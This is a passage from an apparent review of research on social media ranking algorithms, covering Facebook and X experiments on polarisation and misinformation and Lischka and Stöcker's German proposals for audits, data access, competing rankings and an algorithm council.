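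Facebook's ranking had a similar effect on tone. Iyer reports that the chronological feed cut users' exposure to uncivil posts by almost half. It also increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, which at first seems to favour ranking.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) dispute that reading in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to its ranking to limit false claims about election fraud, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Using other Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by around 24% in that period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the temporary changes caused the whole 24% drop and did not affect the chronological feed, the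 difference between the feeds would normally be about 22%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, but it suggests that about half of the apparent benefit may have been temporary.

Cunningham and colleagues mention two studies in which chronological feeds contained more low-quality material than ranked ones. In both, the platform had added measures of quality to its ranking, so the studies are a poor test of Lischka and Stöcker's criticism of ranking by reactions alone.

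### Does the feed change what people think?

Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in polarisation between users of the two feeds after three months. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% of the feed and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Removing reshared posts in a third experiment had no detectable effect on polarisation either.

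Meta's role makes some researchers wary of these results. The company could reject study designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. But Michael Wagner, whose job was to observe and assess the collaboration, said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, though he also called the studies rigorous. A more specific worry is that the emergency changes may have made the ranked feed less divisive than usual, and so harder to improve on.

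Two teams have since found effects on users of X without the company's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 American users install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model picked out political posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts far down for some people and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

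People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the American trend, though the plausible range for the warming is wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not measurably in the survey afterwards. The hostile posts got no more reactions than other political posts, which complicates the idea that hostility always draws more reactions. However, political posts as a whole got more reactions than other posts, so a ranking that favours reactions may still spread hostility by promoting political posts.

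Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking instead of a specially designed one. In the summer of 2023 they assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among those who had used the chronological feed before, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. They also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and fewer had a positive view of Ukraine's president. Democrats' views hardly changed. Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

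Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranking changes whom people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. Turning off a ranking that someone has used for years therefore doesn't remove its earlier influence. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook, since they tested whether removing a ranking undoes its effects, not whether it had any. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. The result held after adjustment for such differences, but unmeasured differences could still have affected it.

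Neither switch changed affective polarisation, though the intervention by Piccardi and colleagues did. The results are compatible because that intervention targeted hostile posts, while switching feeds changes many things at once. On Facebook, for instance, the chronological feed was more civil but also more political and less trustworthy.

### How little comes from Germany

Lischka and Stöcker wrote about German public debate, but of these studies only those by Stieglitz and Dang-Xuan used data from German users. The later experiments were all American, and their measures were designed for a two-party system. A German voter has no single "other party" to feel warm or cold about, and may dislike one rival while hoping for a coalition with another.

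Lischka and Stöcker cite Borgesius and colleagues, who argue that the effect of personalised news on polarisation depends on the political system. They also cite a study from the Netherlands in which Trilling, van Klingeren and Tsfati found no clear link between extreme views and one-sided media use. The political effect of X's algorithm could even run in a different direction in another country. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the ranking promotes whatever engages people most. In the United States in 2023 that was conservative content, but it might be something else in a country with different media and user networks.

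## The paper's proposals, what became of them, and its reception

Studies of users can show what effects a ranking has, but not what it should do. Lischka and Stöcker therefore based their standard on Germany's existing rules for newspapers and broadcasters, from which they took four principles: freedom, diversity, truth and social integration.

### Four principles from media law

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects people's freedom to speak and to inform themselves. In a 1981 ruling on broadcasting, the Federal Constitutional Court held that legislators had to do more than keep the government out. They had to create a system that gave the public comprehensive and accurate information, even if this restricted the stations' own freedom, and could not leave stations to the "free play of forces". American courts rely more on competition between speakers. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote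 in 1927 that the remedy for falsehood was "more speech, not enforced silence", and Facebook argued similarly in Germany that users could answer opinions with their own.

German media law promotes diversity in two ways. A public broadcaster must be balanced within its own programmes, while a newspaper may be one-sided as long as the press as a whole is varied. Lischka and Stöcker noticed that both models are based on the assumption that people will make varied use of a varied supply. For services that rank content, they therefore propose examining the variety of ranking methods, the content on offer and what people read.

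Lischka and Stöcker take their principle of truth mainly from the code of the German Press Council, which requires journalists to respect the truth. The duty concerns how journalists work. They must label a rumour as a rumour, for instance, but a careful report that turns out to be wrong doesn't necessarily breach the code. The paper extends the principle to audience reactions, because a feed that displays thousands of faked likes misleads people about what the public thinks.

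Social integration depends on people exchanging arguments and being willing to change their minds. Lischka and Stöcker admit that this principle is the hardest to transfer, since personalisation by definition works against it. It can also conflict with diversity, because a feed that shows people many opposing views may leave them angrier with each other.

The Constitutional Court had not ruled on how far any of this binds search engines and social networks. Lischka and Stöcker argue that a service that helps people follow politics and take part in debate should meet standards similar to those for media that do the same. They expect such services to commit to truth more than Facebook did in its published News Feed values, which did not mention it, but probably less than editorial media must. They don't say where in that wide range the duty lies.

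American lawyers would object that a ranking is itself protected speech. Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk made this case in a 2012 paper that Google commissioned. They argued that a search engine, much like a newspaper, makes editorial judgements about what users will find interesting and valuable. On this view, a government that prescribed which results were relevant or true would be dictating to an editor.

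Lischka and Stöcker accept the American argument's premise that ranking is editorial but draw a different conclusion. On their view, Google and Facebook are doing what media do, and German law weighs the freedom of media against the public's right to accurate information. This answers the American argument well, but it doesn't settle which rules should apply. Newspapers are editorial too, and in Germany they largely regulate themselves. The court justified stricter rules for broadcasters by their importance for public opinion. The case for treating Facebook like a broadcaster therefore depends more on how much influence it has than on whether its ranking is editorial. Lischka and Stöcker had inferred that influence from surveys of people's habits.

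Most of Lischka and Stöcker's proposals avoid the danger of a state that defines truth, because they give the job to researchers, professional bodies or users.

### The grid

Lischka and Stöcker sort their proposals by who would act (society, organisations or individuals) and by what would change (the algorithms or people's perception).

| Who acts | Changing the algorithms | Changing perception |
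|---|---|---|
| Society | Debate about principles, a range of relevance measures, outside audits | Research into designs that encourage careful thought |
| Organisations | Access for evaluators, new relevance measures, professional ethics, an "Algorithm Council" | Forums with other aims than engagement, warnings about disinformation |
| Individuals | Ethics in developers' training, users' skills with algorithms | A varied media diet, awareness of one's own biases |

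The grid reflects Lischka and Stöcker's view that a problem like fake news has causes in every cell, so no single measure will fix it. They say they are naming approaches for further study, not recommending finished policies. They also call the approaches effective, although they had evidence of an effect for only a few.

### Audits and access to data

In 2017 outsiders could barely check what a ranking did. Facebook and Twitter had restricted the interfaces through which other programs could retrieve data, partly for privacy reasons, and Facebook's terms banned the fake accounts that researchers would need for controlled tests. Lischka and Stöcker list five kinds of audit from a 2014 paper by Christian Sandvig and colleagues:

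1. In a code audit, researchers read the software itself.
2. In a non-invasive user audit, they ask ordinary users what they did and saw.
3. In a scraping audit, a program sends many queries to the service and records the answers.
4. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create invented users who differ in one respect, such as age, and compare what each one sees.
5. In a collaborative audit, volunteers or paid testers pass on what the service shows them.

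Lischka and Stöcker compare the last kind to the panel of households that measures German television ratings. They advise against forcing companies to publish their algorithms and prefer access to data. X's later publication of its code supports this advice, because the code reveals little about why the model favours a particular post.

A collaborative audit took place in Germany that same year. *„Echokammern“ und „Filterblasen“ in digitalen Medien* (2022), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes it. In the five weeks before the federal election of September 2017, more than 1,500 volunteers installed a browser plug-in for the organisation AlgorithmWatch. Every four hours, the plug-in searched Google for sixteen politicians and parties and sent in the results. On average, only one or two of nine results differed between users.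 Searches for parties varied more, mostly because Google showed people their local branches. Katharina Zweig and her co-authors concluded that search engines personalised far less than many people had assumed. The project showed that outsiders can test a claim about filter bubbles without a company's help, at least for search, where everyone can send the same query. Facebook feeds are much harder to compare because users have different friends.

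Germany then legislated on transparency. In *Wer hat Angst vor Algorithmen?* ("Who's afraid of algorithms?", 2018), the communication researcher Ulrike Klinger quotes a draft of the State Media Treaty that defined media intermediaries as services that gather, select and present other people's journalism without combining it into a complete offering of their own. The treaty took effect in November 2020. Section 93 requires intermediaries to explain how they select and rank content, and section 94 forbids them to discriminate against journalistic content.

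Under the treaty, discrimination mainly means departing systematically from the service's own published criteria without good reason, or using criteria that unfairly hinder particular providers. A company can therefore comply if it ranks everyone's articles by engagement and discloses this. The treaty protects publishers from arbitrary treatment but does not require companies to respect truth or integration in their rankings. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Algorithmen in digitalen Medien und ihr Einfluss auf die Meinungsbildung* (2022), parliament's Office of Technology Assessment also found the transparency duty limited in scope and vague about how much companies must explain. Its experts warned that transparency achieves little if nobody can check the companies' statements.

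The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further. It has applied in full since February 2024 and places the strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once a national authority has approved them, researchers can demand internal data from these companies to study risks to public debate and elections. They can also ask for access to public data. The procedure for requesting internal data opened only in October 2025. That month the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were making access to public data too difficult. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law, partly for obstructing researchers.

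This is close to what Lischka and Stöcker wanted, but it doesn't show that they influenced the law. They had taken their proposals from Sandvig and other researchers, who were making the same demands in public.

### Several rankings for one network

In Lischka and Stöcker's boldest proposal, a whole social network or search index could in principle serve as shared infrastructure for competing rankings. They note that there is no technical reason why everyone on Facebook must use Facebook's ranking. In the mid-2000s, they recall, people could export a list of the news sources they followed and load it into another program, which sorted the articles in its own way. In 2017 a service called Nuzzel still did something similar with people's Twitter and Facebook contacts.

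Under the DSA, platforms must state the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. A chronological feed can meet this requirement. But the same company still designs both versions, so the rule lets users opt out of personalisation without giving them a choice of rankings from competing providers.

Bluesky, a social network that began as a project at Twitter, comes much closer. Since 2023 anyone has been able to write a feed for it, which is a separate program that selects from the network's public posts and returns a list for the app to display. Users can subscribe to several feeds and switch between them. One feed might show only posts by scientists, another the most popular posts among a user's contacts.

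Privacy makes the idea harder to apply to Facebook, because an outside ranking would need access to the many posts meant only for friends. In 2018 it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of Facebook users' data through an app, and Facebook restricted its interfaces further. According to the Deutscher Bundestag report, the restrictions also made research harder. Bluesky largely avoids the privacy problem because its posts are public.

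A second difficulty is that a varied supply of rankings helps only if people use it. Lischka and Stöcker raised this point about broadcasting but not about their own proposal. According to the Deutscher Bundestag report, the idea that varied content automatically leads to varied use has been disproved, and there is little reason to expect more of varied algorithms. People could also choose the ranking that flatters them most, which would increase the diversity of methods but harm integration.

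### A press council for algorithms

The "Algorithm Council" appears by name only in the grid, where Lischka and Stöcker describe it as a self-regulatory body. Their model is the German Press Council, which publishers' and journalists' associations founded in 1956 to head off a planned press law. The council hears complaints, decides whether an article broke the press code, and refines the code case by case. Journalists often refer to these decisions when they are unsure what to do. Lischka and Stöcker hoped that developers would come to use a professional code in the same way. They also mention a proposal from a group of machine-learning researchers that companies publish a statement of a system's expected social impact when they launch it.

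Lischka and Stöcker do not say who would sit on such a council or what it could order a company to do. The comparison with the press is also weaker than it looks, because a reader can point out what is wrong with an article, but a user who sees one feed cannot tell whether the ranking systematically favours lies. A council would need the audits and data access first. Publishers also founded their council under the threat of a law, so self-regulation may depend on legislation being a credible alternative.

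In the Deutscher Bundestag report, the technology assessors propose that independent bodies collect complaints, examine the ranking and decide whether it is faulty. A public authority would then make the company correct it. The assessors want society to develop the standards because they fear that the state alone would otherwise steer the flow of information. Their plan includes sanctions, which the Press Council's model lacks, but someone would still have to define a faulty ranking.

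### Informed users and slower design

Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that fewer than half knew that Facebook ranked the posts in their feeds. Not knowing this led some people to misread their feeds. In a study by Meredith Morris, users complained that new mothers were flooding Facebook with baby pictures. Mothers weren't posting that many, but the pictures got a lot of likes and comments, so Facebook placed them higher.

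Eslami's team built a program called FeedVis that showed a person's ranked feed beside an unfiltered one that listed every post in chronological order. Users could also move friends up or down to indicate whom they wanted to see more often. Afterwards, 83% of the participants in one of the team's studies changed how they used Facebook. Some adjusted their settings, and others became more careful with the "like" button because they now knew it had consequences. One woman left Facebook, saying she felt "like I was being lied to".

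Lischka and Stöcker suggest similar demonstrations in schools and presume the effect would last. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, and its participants had looked closely at their own feeds with researchers. A lesson about someone else's feed might have less effect. The more careful likes also suggest that people can react more thoughtfully, and perhaps give a better signal, once they understand what their reactions do.

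A year later, knowledge of algorithms was still scarce in Germany. Klinger cites a survey for the Bertelsmann Stiftung from spring 2018 in which only about 10% of Germans thought they knew fairly exactly how algorithms work. She suspects the real share was lower, since people were rating themselves. She adds that by asking platforms to delete hatred and lies automatically, the public was trusting software it did not understand to tell truth from falsehood.

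Other proposals would slow users down. NRKbeta, a site of the Norwegian public broadcaster, began asking readers three multiple-choice questions about certain articles before they could comment. One of its editors hoped that spending fifteen seconds on the quiz would "take the edge off the rant mode". The quiz also makes it more likely that commenters have read the article, though someone who has read it closely can still insult its author. Lischka and Stöcker had only the editor's expectation as evidence, not a comparison of comments with and without the quiz.

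Lischka and Stöcker had better evidence for warning people about false claims in advance. Sander van der Linden and colleagues found in a large sample that such warnings could neutralise the effect of false claims about climate change. Lischka and Stöcker call this inoculation and point out that anyone can use it. When Donald Trump attacked the "dishonest media", or the German far right shouted "Lügenpresse" (lying press), they were inoculating their followers against accurate reports.

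### Reception

Lischka and Stöcker presented their work in May 2017 at re:publica, a conference on digital society in Berlin. The news site netzpolitik.org covered the talk and asked in its headline whether digital manipulation of behaviour was widespread and successful. It filed the article under *Verfügbarkeitsheuristik*, the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to think something is common because they can easily recall an example. The foundation later put a video of the talk, with a dubbed English version, on the site now called reframeTech.

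The paper was published when many others were already debating the subject. For the Deutscher Bundestag report, researchers collected 745 longer articles on digitalisation and algorithms in news media, which 41 German outlets published between January 2016 and August 2017. The word "Algorithmen" appeared 486 times and "Filterblase" 123 times.

Three later German publications on the same subject do not cite the paper. The first is the Deutscher Bundestag's technology assessment report, which covers rankings, filter bubbles, audits and data access at length. It does cite a 2018 paper that Lischka wrote with Julia Krüger for the foundation, in a passage on testing software for discrimination. The report also relied on an expert opinion from the Hans-Bredow-Institut, so some of the 2017 argument may have reached it indirectly, but nothing in the report shows this.

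The German Bundestag's research services (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) conclude that echo chambers and filter bubbles exist but have much weaker effects than many people assume, and that the worries are not justified at present. They would reconsider if personalised content became people's main source of information. This is compatible with the 2017 paper, in which Lischka and Stöcker considered the fears only partly justified, though the research services do not mention either of them. Klinger cites the foundation's survey but not the paper.

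This was a small response from parliament, which was investigating the same question. The paper may have had readers who never cited it, especially since Lischka and Stöcker wrote it for a general audience and released it under a free licence so that others could build on it.

### What the authors and the foundation did next

Lischka and Stöcker kept their main argument in the following months. In his Munich talk of October 2017, Lischka repeated the paper's conclusion and put it more sharply, saying that "weak artificial intelligence" was now creating the public sphere. By "weak" he meant software that does one task, such as sorting posts, without any general understanding. Stöcker and Lischka restated the contrast between journalists' criteria and ranking signals in *Wie algorithmische Prozesse Öffentlichkeit strukturieren*, a chapter for a book on automation in state and society.

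The foundation moved on to algorithms in general. *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* ("So that machines serve people"), by Krüger and Lischka, discusses ways to make algorithmic processes serve society, well beyond news and debate. In 2019 the foundation and the think tank iRights.Lab published *Algo.Rules*, a set of rules for people who design algorithmic systems. The rules took up the idea of a professional ethic for developers but did not include a council to hear complaints.
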